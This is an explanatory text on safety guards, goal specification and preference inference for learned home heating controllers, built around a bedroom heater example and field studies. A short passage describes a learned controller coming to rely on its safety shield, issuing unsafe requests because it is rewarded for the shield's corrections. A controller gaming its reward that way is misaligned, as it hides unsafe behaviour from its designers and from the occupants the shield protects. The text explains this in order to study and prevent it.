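The calculation works backwards from the 26 °C limit. The room must be no warmer than 26 − 0.6 = 25.4 °C when an "on" step ends, so it must be no warmer than 25.4 − 0.5 = 24.9 °C when the step begins. The guard therefore blocks "on" above 24.9 °C. A room at 25.5 °C straight after heating is still below the limit, but it is outside the winning region because switching off may no longer keep it within the limit.

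If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.5 °C, a reading of 24.4 °C might mean 24.9 °C, so the threshold falls to 24.4 °C. Other changes move it further:

| Guard's circumstances | Blocks "on" above a reading of |
|---|---|
| Three-minute steps, exact thermometer | 24.9 °C |
| Three-minute steps, error up to 0.5 °C | 24.4 °C |
| The same, with a reading that may be one step old | 23.9 °C |
| One-minute steps, error up to 0.5 °C | 24.7 °C |
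| Half-hour steps, error up to 0.5 °C | 19.9 °C |

With half-hour steps, the guard would block heating in a room that is already at 20 °C, which would make the heater almost useless. Learned heating controllers often decide that slowly. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) chose half-hour decisions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* so that the heat pump would start less often. A guard should usually run on its own, faster clock, however slowly the controller decides.

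The guard must also be able to act on its calculations even if the main relay sticks, so it needs the second relay listed among the heater's safety functions.

### Guards on real heating and cooling

Few learned building controllers have been used outside simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the studies they examined had tested a controller in a real building.

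*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that ran in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana from 23 January to 23 February 2025. Every hour, it chose the setpoint of a heat pump's thermostat. It started by imitating the previous controller and then updated itself, mostly once a day. A fixed layer blocked any setpoint below 17 °C, whatever the controller had learned.

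The controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. After the researchers corrected for indoor temperature, the saving fell to 8%. The house averaged 18.3 °C, against an average preference of 19.5 °C, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. In two of those reports, both the setpoint and the room were at 18 °C, so nothing triggered the guard.

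The researchers write that the 17 °C floor kept the house from ever reaching unsafe temperatures. But the floor restricts only what the controller can request. If the heat pump had broken down, the rooms could have cooled well below 17 °C without the controller breaking the rule.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a more elaborate guard for a learned hotel cooling system that runs on one small computer in the building. No part of the guard learns. It lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes and makes it hold a position for three steps. If the measured rate of violations reaches 60%, the guard restricts the controller to giving advice. That threshold might be tolerable for comfort but would be far too lenient for a limit that protects a life.

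A decision takes under 0.2 seconds, so the hardware easily keeps up with a five-minute cycle. The system has run on 104 cooling units since 19 September 2026, but only in *shadow mode*, computing commands that never reach the valves. The rate limit barely engaged, at 5.6 percentage points on average. This is mildly encouraging about the controller, but it can't show that the guard would protect a room.

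The rate limit protects the valves from abrupt changes, but it also means that a fully open valve would need at least 50 minutes to close. A heater's emergency "off" command should never be subject to such a limit.

### How guards fail

**A shared sensor** can mislead both the controller and the guard. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a guard can repeat the planner's error if both use the same corrupted camera stream. In the bedroom, a curtain might trap cold air from the window around the only thermometer, which then reads 19 °C when the room is at 27 °C. The schedule calls for heat and the guard allows it. The guard's log looks normal, so the failure becomes apparent only when a second thermometer gives a different reading or an occupant complains.

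Two thermometers will also disagree when both are working properly. In the Indiana house, the learned controller measured air in the return duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. Mulayim and colleagues found that the thermostat often stopped the heating early. A cautious guard can use the warmer reading for the 26 °C limit and the colder one for frost protection.

**A wrong model of the room** makes the threshold wrong even if every reading is correct. If the owner moves the heater to a small room that needs only 75 Wh per degree, an "on" step can add 1 °C and the stored heat can add another 1.2 °C. A guard that still allows heating at 24.9 °C could then let the room reach 27.1 °C. The error shows when the temperature rises by more than 0.5 °C in one step, which should be impossible under the model. The guard can record each such rise and lower its threshold.

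The guard should not use the controller's learned model, even though that model adapts to the room, because it can drift into error. In the Indiana house, the model's value for the warming effect of sunlight became negative, as if sunshine cooled the house. A guard using that model would have permitted extra heating on sunny days.

**There may be no safe action left.** Manjavacas and colleagues ran their controller in an occupied house near Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Sunshine often warmed rooms to or above their upper comfort limit when the heating valves were already fully closed. The excess was small, with brief peaks of less than 1 °C, but the controller could not correct it. The sign of this failure is a temperature that keeps rising while the guard blocks all heating. *Physical AI* (2026) lists a feasible corrective action and a fallback among the things a guard needs. For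 a heating system that cannot cool, the fallback can only be an alarm.

A safe command may also fail to reach the device. The Madrid valves received their commands over Wi-Fi, and the relays used for this usually sit in a metal enclosure that weakens the signal. Manjavacas and colleagues found that a lost connection could delay a valve until the next decision, half an hour later. The heater's guard should therefore be next to the relay rather than on a server.

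Two limits can also conflict. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated Swiss apartment where a guard keeps heating within an energy budget set by the grid operator. The guard divides the remaining energy by the remaining time to find the average power it can still allow. Heating always stayed within the budget, but the room left its comfort range slightly more often than without the guard.

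The result could be much worse for the bedroom heater. Suppose its energy budget is 1.5 kWh for two hours on a −5 °C evening, and it uses 1.2 kWh in the first hour. The guard can then allow an average of only 300 W in the second hour, and the room falls from about 20 °C to below 15 °C. The designers have to decide beforehand which limit to break when the device can't meet them all, and it should exceed a grid operator's budget before it gives up frost protection.

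**Limits can be so tight that people disable the guard.** If the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high, the heater's guard blocks heating at a true 23.9 °C, so the room may never reach the dial's top setting of 24 °C. An occupant who feels cold may move the thermometer towards the window or buy a second heater with no guard. The warning signs are frequent blocks just under the limit, followed by the dial being turned to maximum or the room warming while the heater is off.

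With better prediction, a guard can be less restrictive and still enforce the same limit. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) compares two guards in a simulation of four rooms, two of which had to stay at or below 26 °C. Both guards kept to the limit, but the one that predicted 40 steps ahead let the other two rooms get closer to their 20 °C target than the one without prediction.

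**A learner can come to rely on its guard.** Suppose the schedule requests full power all night and the guard keeps switching it off. The room stays just under the limit, and if the software credits the schedule with that result, the software has no basis for changing it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this effect for shields that replace unsafe actions. If the learner receives the reward earned by the replacement, unsafe requests can become part of its best strategy. Penalising these requests helps but may not eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty.

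The guard keeps the room temperature within the limit, so the temperature alone will not reveal the problem. Designers can instead count violations in the commands before the guard changes them, as *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) does. One rule-based controller had a violation score of 0.736 before correction and 0.302 afterwards, so only the guard made it look ordinary. The study also ran the controllers without the guard, and a learned controller trained to need fewer corrections remained the safest.

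For the heater, removing the guard is acceptable only in simulation. In a real bedroom, the manufacturer can record how often each night the guard intervenes. A rising count means the guard is handling more of the thermostat's routine temperature control.

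## Writing the goal as rules, settings and costs

Limits stop the bedroom heater from doing harm, but a heater that only kept the pipes from freezing would satisfy all of them. Someone also has to state what the heater should achieve, in a form its controller can follow. Designers and owners mostly use four forms.

| Form | Heater example | Who usually writes it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
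| Setpoint and schedule | 20 °C from 7:00 to 9:00 | Occupant, installer or learning software | Gives a temperature without the reason for it |
| If-then rule | If the window opens, turn the heater off | Owner, in an app | Covers one moment and misses others |
| Temporal rule | The heater is never on while the window is open | Engineer, or an owner with a suitable tool | Forbids something but asks for nothing |
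| Cost to minimise | Energy used plus discomfort | Engineer | Puts the wrong weight on comfort |

One product can combine rules, settings and costs. The bedroom heater could follow a schedule, switch off when a window is open and use a cost to decide how warm to keep the room.

### Setpoints and schedules

A setpoint is the easiest goal to check, because anyone with a thermometer can see whether the room is at 20 °C. But it leaves the software to determine how to reach that temperature. *A Learning Agent for Heat-Pump Thermostat Control* (Urieli and Stone, 2013) describes a common thermostat for homes with a heat pump, which uses little electricity in mild weather, and an auxiliary electric heater, which uses about twice as much. If the owner asks for 69 to 75 °F (about 21 to 24 °C), the thermostat follows thresholds chosen by its designers. It starts the heat pump below 68 °F and runs it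 until the house passes 70 °F. Below 66 °F it starts the auxiliary heater instead.

A thermostat schedule sets only temperatures and times, so an owner who wants to save energy can write one that wastes it. In Urieli and Stone's simulated homes, the occupants were out from seven in the morning until six in the evening. Turning the system off for those hours could use over 7% more energy than leaving the thermostat on all day, because the house was so cold by six that the thermostat ran the auxiliary heater for a long time. The rooms could also take several hours to warm up.

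### If-then rules and the open window

Many home automation apps, including Samsung SmartThings and Home Assistant, let owners write rules of the form "IF something happens, THEN do something". Researchers call this *trigger-action programming*. Some apps also allow a condition, as in "IF the window opens WHILE the heater is on, THEN turn the heater off."

Most people can write simple rules. *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) cites several usability studies, including one from 2014 by Ur, McManus and colleagues, in which people with no programming experience wrote working rules. People start to have trouble when behaviour depends on timing or on several rules at once.

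A common mistake is to confuse an event, which happens at one moment, such as the window opening, with a state, which lasts, such as the window being open. An owner who writes "If the window is open, turn the heater off" probably means the rule to apply for as long as the window is open, but an app that reacts only to events will apply it once, when the window opens. The table shows the result on a morning when the schedule starts a second heating period at 7:30.

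| Time | What happens | Heater, if the app reacts to the event | Heater, if the app enforces the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The window is closed and the schedule calls for heat | On | On |
| 7:10 | Someone opens the window | Off | Off |
| 7:30 | The schedule starts its second heating period | On | Off |
| 8:00 | Someone closes the window | On | On |

With the event version, the heater runs beside an open window for half an hour and uses up to 0.75 kWh. If the schedule had no 7:30 start, the heater would instead stay off after the window closed, because no rule turns it back on.

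Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, criticised earlier proposals for richer rules because they neglected this distinction. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, still described the confusion as frequent among non-programmers and looked for wording that would prevent it.

People also struggle to spot a faulty rule by reading it. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) identified ten classes of bug, involving timing, the order of events, and wrong expectations about what a rule does. They showed 153 people a series of rules, half of which had bugs, and asked what each rule would do. For most classes, people predicted the behaviour less accurately when the rule had a bug. An owner who rereads the window rule after a cold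 night may therefore still think it is correct.

Rules can also conflict. If one occupant's rule sets the bedroom to 16 °C at ten o'clock and another's sets it to 20 °C, the result may depend on which rule the app runs last. In *Supporting End-User Debugging of Trigger-Action Rules for IoT Applications*, Manca, Paternò and colleagues expect some applications to involve hundreds of connected objects. A home with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, more than anyone would check by eye.

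### Stating what must always hold

A temporal rule describes what must hold at all times and leaves software to work out the actions. The rule "The heater is never on while the window is open" covers the 7:30 start even if nobody thought of that case. Engineers can write such rules in the same kind of temporal logic they use for shields.

Zhang and colleagues asked 71 users of smart devices to write ten such statements each, which they call *properties*. Nearly all the properties fitted seven templates. Half the participants first saw four examples, which changed what they wrote. Without examples, about 41% of the properties concerned a single state, such as "Smart refrigerator should always be on", and 26% restricted an event to certain conditions, such as never opening a window while the air conditioning is on. With examples, 15% concerned a single state and 41% restricted an event. Examples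 on a setup screen could influence what owners ask for in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues' system, AutoTap, lets people fill in these templates from menus. It then writes if-then rules that make the property hold, or repairs the rules that the owner already has. For the heater and window, it would work like this:

1. **Model the devices.** AutoTap draws a diagram of every combination of states and the events that lead from one to another. The heater and window have four combinations. The diagram includes the owner's existing rules. It also separates events the system can cause, such as switching off the heater, from those it can only detect, such as someone opening a window by hand.
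2. **Find the steps that break the property.** AutoTap looks for every event that leads from an acceptable combination to a forbidden one. There are two here: the window opens while the heater is on, and the heater starts while the window is open.
3. **Write a rule for each step.** The new rule takes the system straight out of the forbidden combination. For example, "IF the window opens WHILE the heater is on, THEN turn the heater off."
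4. **Narrow any existing rule that causes the problem.** "At 7:30, turn the heater on" becomes "At 7:30, WHILE the window is closed, turn the heater on."

The method leaves all other behaviour alone. That matters because a program could also satisfy the property by disabling the heater completely.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people do better with properties than with rules by giving 78 people seven tasks each from a set of 14. On every task, people who wrote properties succeeded more often than people who wrote rules, but the difference was statistically significant for only five tasks. The advantage was largest where one property replaced several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum kept getting stuck on the cord of an open curtain. Under 5% of the people writing rules covered both ways this could happen, while over 55% of those writing properties succeeded. The groups did about equally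 well at stopping a room from getting too hot, which took only one rule. The tasks probably favoured the property interface, because the researchers based them partly on properties that people had written earlier.

People also make mistakes when writing properties. Some participants wrote that the open curtain and the running vacuum should "always occur together", which would start the vacuum whenever someone opened the curtain. In a separate survey of 447 people, the share who wrote an appropriate property ranged from zero for some scenarios to over 90% for others. The participants also didn't always object to the rule patterns that checking tools flag as suspicious, so a tool that changed those patterns without telling the owner could remove something the owner liked.

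AutoTap's repairs were reliable when the properties were correct. It found working rules for 157 of the study's 158 sets of correct properties. The exception required an open oven door to close and lock at once when a particular person entered the kitchen, but AutoTap could add only one action at a time. The researchers also deliberately damaged some correct programs, and AutoTap repaired 23 of the 25 damaged versions. Both failures resembled a rule that set the thermostat to 81 °F when the temperature was above 80 °F. This rule kept triggering itself, and AutoTap did not count the states in between as violations.

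The same leniency means that AutoTap's rules cannot replace a guard. Under the rule "IF the heater turns on WHILE the window is open, THEN turn the heater off", the heater still comes on briefly, which is harmless for a heater but not for a mower blade. AutoTap also assumes that commands work, so it would treat the problem as solved even if the heater's relay had stuck closed.

A property can also hold in a way nobody wanted. If the bedroom window had a motor, AutoTap could keep the heater from running beside an open window by closing the window. It ranks actions that reverse the trigger last, so when the heater started at six, it would rank closing the window above switching the heater off. The noise of the motor would then wake someone who likes fresh air at night. AutoTap can offer the owner a choice of repairs, but the owner has to realise that the choice matters.

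AutoTap has no way to compromise between properties that contradict each other. Given "the window should always be open" and "the window should never be open while the air conditioner is on", it reports that no rules can guarantee both.

### Putting a price on discomfort

A cost lets the controller balance competing aims. For the bedroom heater, the cost can combine the energy used with the discomfort of a room that is too cold or too warm.

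Let *T* be the temperature the heater holds and *T\** the temperature the occupant prefers. The software usually has to infer *T\** from behaviour, but suppose for now that it is known. The room loses 50 W for every degree it is warmer than outdoors, so keeping it one degree warmer for an hour takes 0.05 kWh. Call this heating cost *k*. Suppose discomfort grows with the square of the distance from *T\**, so that being 2 °C off is four times as bad as being 1 °C off. The total cost of an hour is then

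*C*(*T*) = *k*(*T* − *T*outdoors) + λ(*T* − *T\**)²

The weight λ is the energy, in kWh, that the designers consider as bad as spending an hour 1 °C away from the preferred temperature. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

*k* + 2λ(*T* − *T\**) = 0, so *T* = *T\** − *k*/(2λ)

The heater therefore settles *k*/(2λ) degrees below what the occupant prefers. The table gives the result for an occupant who prefers 20 °C.

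| Weight λ | Gap below preference | Room settles at | Energy saved per day, compared with 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 °C | 19.9 °C | 0.15 kWh |
| 0.05 | 0.5 °C | 19.5 °C | 0.6 kWh |
| 0.0125 | 2 °C | 18 °C | 2.4 kWh |

The room is always colder than the occupant prefers, however large λ is. With λ = 0.0125, an occupant who set the dial to 20 °C would see 18 °C on the thermometer and might reasonably think the heater was broken, even though it was minimising its cost. If the occupant then turned the dial to 22 °C to get 20 °C, software that learned from the dial would record a preference for 22 °C.

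The outdoor temperature doesn't affect the gap, provided the heater is powerful enough to keep the room at the controller's target. If the designers measure both costs in money, the gap depends on the price of electricity. An evening tariff three times the usual price would triple *k*, so with a weight that normally gives a gap of 0.5 °C, the controller would aim for 1.5 °C below the family's preferred temperature at dinner time.

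Many designs instead use a discomfort cost that is zero within a comfortable range and rises by a fixed amount β for each degree outside it. If β is larger than *k*, the heater holds the room at the lower edge of the range. If β is smaller than *k*, letting the room cool saves more than it adds in discomfort, so the heater lets the temperature fall to the frost limit. With *k* = 0.05, changing β from 0.06 to 0.04 would take the room from, say, 19 °C down to 7 °C on a freezing night. With the squared cost, the temperature changes gradually as the weight changes, so a slightly wrong weight does much less harm.

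*HMPC-assisted Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared controllers for a simulated home with air conditioning, solar panels and a battery. Two of them learned from the same hand-written objective, which included a penalty of β for each degree outside the comfortable range. Both kept the home almost entirely within that range in the test month, but energy cost $114.76 with one and $129.27 with the other. So even an exact objective does not settle how a learned controller will behave, because controllers can differ in how well they optimise it.

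The method that He and colleagues developed learns its objective from examples of good decisions instead of using a hand-written one, and it reduced the cost to $103.76. But the examples came from another program, which the researchers had told to keep the home within a comfortable range they chose. The researchers still chose the goal, but at an earlier step, where an occupant would be even less likely to find it.

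### Who should set the weight

An occupant with a newborn would want a large λ. A manufacturer that advertises low bills would want a small one, as would an electricity company short of power on winter evenings. Changing λ from 0.05 to 0.0125 makes the bedroom 1.5 °C colder and saves 75 W. A million such heaters would save 75 MW, about the output of a small power station. Changing λ would take only a software update and would not show on the dial.

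The occupants have the best claim to set λ, because they feel the cold and usually pay the bill. Few could choose between 0.05 and 0.0125, but most could say how much colder than their setting the room may be to save energy. The software can calculate λ from that answer. For someone who accepts 1 °C, λ is *k*/(2 × 1), or 0.025. The manufacturer would still have to choose a default and should state it in degrees on the box or in the app.

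An electricity company can fairly influence the result by charging more when power is scarce. This raises *k*, and an occupant who cares more about warmth can raise λ in response. Controlling the heater remotely is more intrusive, particularly if the company can lock the dial. Pricing also has a drawback, because an increase that a rich household ignores may leave a poor household too cold.

The argument for letting the occupants choose λ is weaker when somebody else pays. If heating is included in the rent, the tenant loses nothing by choosing a very large λ, while the landlord, who pays for the heat but doesn't feel the cold, has reason to prefer a small one. A minimum temperature that the landlord cannot lower and a maximum that the tenant cannot raise would probably work better than asking them to agree on a weight.

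Occupants also disagree with each other. Suppose one prefers 18 °C, the other prefers 22 °C, and the heater adds up their discomfort with λ = 0.05 for each. The best temperature is the average of their preferences minus *k*/(4λ), which is 19.75 °C. Neither of them is comfortable, and either can gain by exaggerating. If the second occupant claims to prefer 24 °C, the top of the dial, the room goes to 20.75 °C. A household that talks about the temperature can do better, perhaps by keeping the bedroom cool and the living room warm. Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues (2021), in *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs*, call for home-programming tools that better reflect how households live together.

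### Goals in two older learned controllers

Urieli and Stone designed a learning controller to fix the wasteful heat-pump schedule. Its objective was to minimise energy use plus a penalty of 100,000 times the square of how far, in °F, the temperature was outside the comfortable range at six in the evening. This weight was so large that the penalty worked almost as a limit. If the energy term was in kWh, missing the range by a tenth of a degree counted as much as using 1,000 kWh.

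The controller spent its first three days choosing actions at random to learn how the house responded. After that, while the occupants were out, it predicted every six minutes how late it could start heating and still have the house ready by six o'clock. Urieli and Stone simulated a year in homes of 21 sizes with weather from New York, Boston and Chicago. Compared with leaving the ordinary thermostat on all day, the controller saved 7.0 to 14.5% of the energy, or 5.7 to 12.4% when they included the three days of random actions.

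Even the very large penalty did not guarantee comfort. In one simulated New York house, the temperature was outside the range at six on 23 days of the year, although never by more than 1.6 °F (0.9 °C). With the same penalty but without the safety margin that Urieli and Stone had added to the controller's predictions, the number of misses rose to 138. A heavier penalty makes a controller do more to avoid a cold house it predicts, but it does not help when the controller fails to predict one.

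*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for a larger system, which chose settings for the machines that supply chilled water. DeepMind and Google tested it with the building-controls company Trane at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The team knew that small violations of the comfort and operating requirements were acceptable, but they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for them, so they made energy the only cost and turned everything else into constraints. Whether penalties or constraints work better is still an open question, which *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines for building control.

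The constraints were difficult to collect because the facility managers could look at a situation and say whether something was wrong, but had never had to list every requirement in advance or express them mathematically. After many discussions, the team had 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. One stopped the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Another set a maximum water temperature that depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

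Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the action constraints. It discarded those it predicted would break a measurement constraint, allowing a margin for uncertainty in its predictions, and usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

The first list of constraints was wrong in several places, and the team discovered this in three ways:

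- Sometimes the controller had no settings left to choose from. The engineers traced this to constraints that contradicted each other and worked with Trane to correct them.
- The team regularly compared the controller's decisions with those of Trane's existing rule-based controller. Several times the old controller had done something sensible that the constraints prohibited, so the team relaxed them.
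- Both controllers sometimes violated the same constraint, which suggested that it was too tight for any controller to meet.

All three checks find constraints that are too strict. A missing constraint is harder to notice, because the controller uses the extra freedom and somebody has to recognise that the result is bad. For the bedroom heater, designers could make the second comparison before release by running an ordinary thermostat on the same winter's recorded data and looking at every hour in which its output differs from the controller's.

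The team alternated the controllers daily for three months at each site and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It met the measurement constraints about as often as the old controller. Luo and colleagues conclude from this that the occupants were equally comfortable, but the constraints came from the building managers, so that conclusion depends on how well the managers knew what occupants wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

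Some more recent controllers have run in homes, including one that Mulayim and colleagues tested in Indiana. They estimate that installing it in another house would take about a third less engineering work than *model predictive control*, which plans ahead using a model of the building. The temperature in the Indiana house fell 1.2 °C short of what its occupants preferred, partly because its sensors gave different readings. In the bedroom heater's formula, that gap would correspond to a λ of about 0.02.

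Some designers have put comfort ahead of energy savings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a learned controller that Silvestri and colleagues ran in a real building for a two-month cooling season. It controlled the indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based alternative and used no more energy, so measuring energy use alone would have missed the improvement.

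Measuring the benefit is difficult in any building because nobody can observe what the old controller would have done in the same weather. The hotel system that Ali and colleagues are running in shadow mode includes a separate learned model that estimates this. The model is useful, but it can be wrong. Luo and colleagues' alternating days provide stronger evidence where occupants will tolerate them.

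## Inferring preferences from what people do

The cost formula for the bedroom heater treated *T\**, the occupant's preferred temperature, as known. No sensor measures it, so a heater that learns has to estimate it from what the occupant does, such as turning the dial, switching the heater off or leaving it alone all winter.

*Reinforcement learning* trains software by trial and error to find the actions that earn the most reward, which a designer has usually written down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the reward a person was pursuing from their actions. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For the heater, the reward is the discomfort and energy cost with its sign reversed.

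An action alone doesn't reveal a person's goal. Someone who opens a bedroom window in January may be too hot, or may be cold but want to air out the smell of paint. The software needs a list of goals the person might have, a starting probability for each, and a model of how someone with each goal would act. It can then work out which goals make the observed behaviour likely.

Inferring preferences from behaviour can work very well with enough data. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%, and is the largest published application they know of. A bedroom heater has far less data, perhaps a few turns of the dial each month.

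### A model of how people choose

The usual model assumes that people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes don't. If *U*(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the person, the probability of choosing it is

P(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*b*))

where the sum runs over all the options *b*. Researchers call such a person *Boltzmann-rational*. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose an occupant prefers 20 °C, discomfort is the square of the gap, and the only choices are 20 and 21 °C. With β = 0 they choose at random. With β = 1 they choose 20 °C 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

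Rawat and Rust point out that economists use the same formula but explain it differently. In their version, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they know. This explanation often makes more sense for a heater. An occupant who sets 23 °C on one night in thirty may have knocked the dial, but may also have had a cold.

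Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

P(*T\** | behaviour) = P(behaviour | *T\**) × P(*T\**) / P(behaviour)

The software multiplies the starting probability of each preferred temperature by the chance that someone with that preference would have behaved as observed. It then divides by P(behaviour) so that the results add up to one.

### A night without an override

Suppose the occupant prefers 19, 21 or 23 °C, and the software initially treats all three as equally likely. The room is at 20 °C all night and nobody touches the dial.

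The choice is between leaving the heater alone, with a value of −*d*², where *d* is the gap between the room and the preferred temperature, and turning the dial. Turning the dial removes the discomfort but has a value of −3 because of the bother, which makes it about as bad as a gap of 1.7 °C. With β = 1, the choice formula becomes

P(override) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*d*² − 3)))

The last two columns of the table give the probability of each preference after a silent night.

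| Preferred temperature | Gap *d* | Chance of an override if awake | Probability if the occupant was awake in the room | Probability if there was an even chance of being asleep or out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | 1 °C | 0.119 | 0.499 | 0.395 |
| 21 °C | 1 °C | 0.119 | 0.499 | 0.395 |
| 23 °C | 3 °C | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.210 |

An occupant who was awake and left the dial alone in a 20 °C room almost certainly does not prefer 23 °C, because someone three degrees too cold would nearly always have turned it. If the occupant may have been asleep or out, 23 °C remains a serious possibility. In either case, leaving the dial alone doesn't show whether they prefer 19 or 21 °C, since both are one degree from the room's temperature.

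The assumption about sleep also changes what the heater should do. If discomfort grows with the square of the difference between the room temperature and the occupant's preferred temperature, and energy is free, the best setting is the average of the possible preferences, weighted by their probabilities. That is 20.0 °C if the occupant was awake, and 20.6 °C if there was an even chance that they were asleep.

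More nights without an override don't necessarily help. Suppose there is an even chance that this occupant sleeps soundly every night, rather than a separate even chance each night. After a week without an override, the probability of 23 °C is 0.262, higher than after one night. After a month it is 0.328, almost back to the initial one in three. An occupant who was awake would very probably have touched the dial at least once in a month, so the best explanation for a month without an override is that the occupant was never awake. If the software instead treated each night's sleep as independent, it would put the probability of 23 °C at 0.006 after a week, which is far too low.

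The effort of using the dial matters as well. If an occupant has arthritis and the effort counts as 10 instead of 3, the probability that they prefer 23 °C is still 0.268 after a night when they don't touch the dial, even if they were awake throughout.

Leaving a thermostat alone is evidence that someone is comfortable only to the extent that they would have adjusted it if they weren't. A cautious design would count an hour without adjustments as evidence only if the motion sensor had detected someone moving about. Even then, it could mistake a guest who doesn't know where the dial is for someone who likes the temperature.

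### Why more data may not settle it

Ng and Russell's paper describes the complete set of rewards for which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and that early methods used a rule of thumb to choose one.

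Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the best choice unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear with more varied observations. An occupant who always sets 18 °C might like a cool room or might be worried about the bill, and the settings they choose during a few weeks of cheaper electricity could show which.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse problem, which arises when the software allows for people making mistakes. The software must then treat behaviour as depending on both what the person wants and a *planner*, the person's way of turning wants into actions, but its only data is the behaviour.

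An occupant turns the dial to 21 °C every night at ten. She may want 21 °C and be good at getting what she wants. She may have no preference and turn the dial out of habit. Or she may hate 21 °C and always choose the worst available setting. All three explanations predict her behaviour equally well, although the last is absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner (a way of choosing actions given a reward) would produce that behaviour from that reward. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could not help.

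When there are too many possible explanations, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the explanation. A program can turn a sensible explanation into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, and these changes add very little to the program's length. The explanation with no preferences is among the shortest. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than these because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

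Any engineer designing a heater would assume that the user doesn't hate every temperature she chooses. The engineer has to supply this assumption because it can't be inferred from the dial readings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They conclude that people share assumptions of this kind, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree.

The doubtful cases for a heater are much less strange in practice. Its designers have to decide whether a repeated setting is a preference or a habit, and whether an unusual one is a mistake or a response to something no sensor measured. These decisions affect what the heater does, so they belong in its specification along with the setpoints and costs.

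### The thermostat as a valve

Many people turn a thermostat far above the temperature they want because they think the room will warm up faster. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) describes two beliefs about how thermostats work. In the *feedback theory*, the thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. In the *valve theory*, the dial controls how much heat comes out, like a tap. A well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator pedal.

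The valve theory is wrong about the bedroom heater because its element has only one power level in normal use. When it is 0 °C outside, warming the room from 16 to 20 °C takes about an hour whether the dial is set to 20 or 24 °C. If the occupant forgets to turn the dial back from 24 °C, the room reaches that temperature an hour and a half after it reaches 20 °C, and staying there takes 200 W more than staying at 20 °C.

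Kempton estimated, on thin evidence, that 25 to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of 12 people he and his colleagues interviewed in detail in Michigan, two held the full theory and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would heat a cold house faster. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a more recent British study, also found people with inaccurate ideas about the thermostat and the heating system as a whole.

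Even at the lower estimate, a learning heater could badly misjudge what people want. Suppose 90 of 100 occupants in cold bedrooms want 20 °C and 10 want 24 °C, the top setting, and a third of people turn the dial to the top when cold. The 10 who want 24 °C choose that setting, but so do 30 of those who want 20 °C. Software that took the setting literally would be wrong about 30 of the 40 people who chose it.

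Detailed records of what people do may not reveal why they do it. Kempton also had hourly thermostat readings from 26 houses in New Jersey. In one house the setting changed at sensible times, such as eight in the morning and noon. In another it changed at least hourly whenever someone seemed to be awake, and over two years it ranged from 61 to 85 °F (16 to 29 °C). Kempton attributed this to the valve theory, but had not interviewed the household and acknowledged that people arguing over the temperature could have produced the same pattern. With only the dial readings, a heater could not distinguish a mistaken occupant from a disagreement between occupants.

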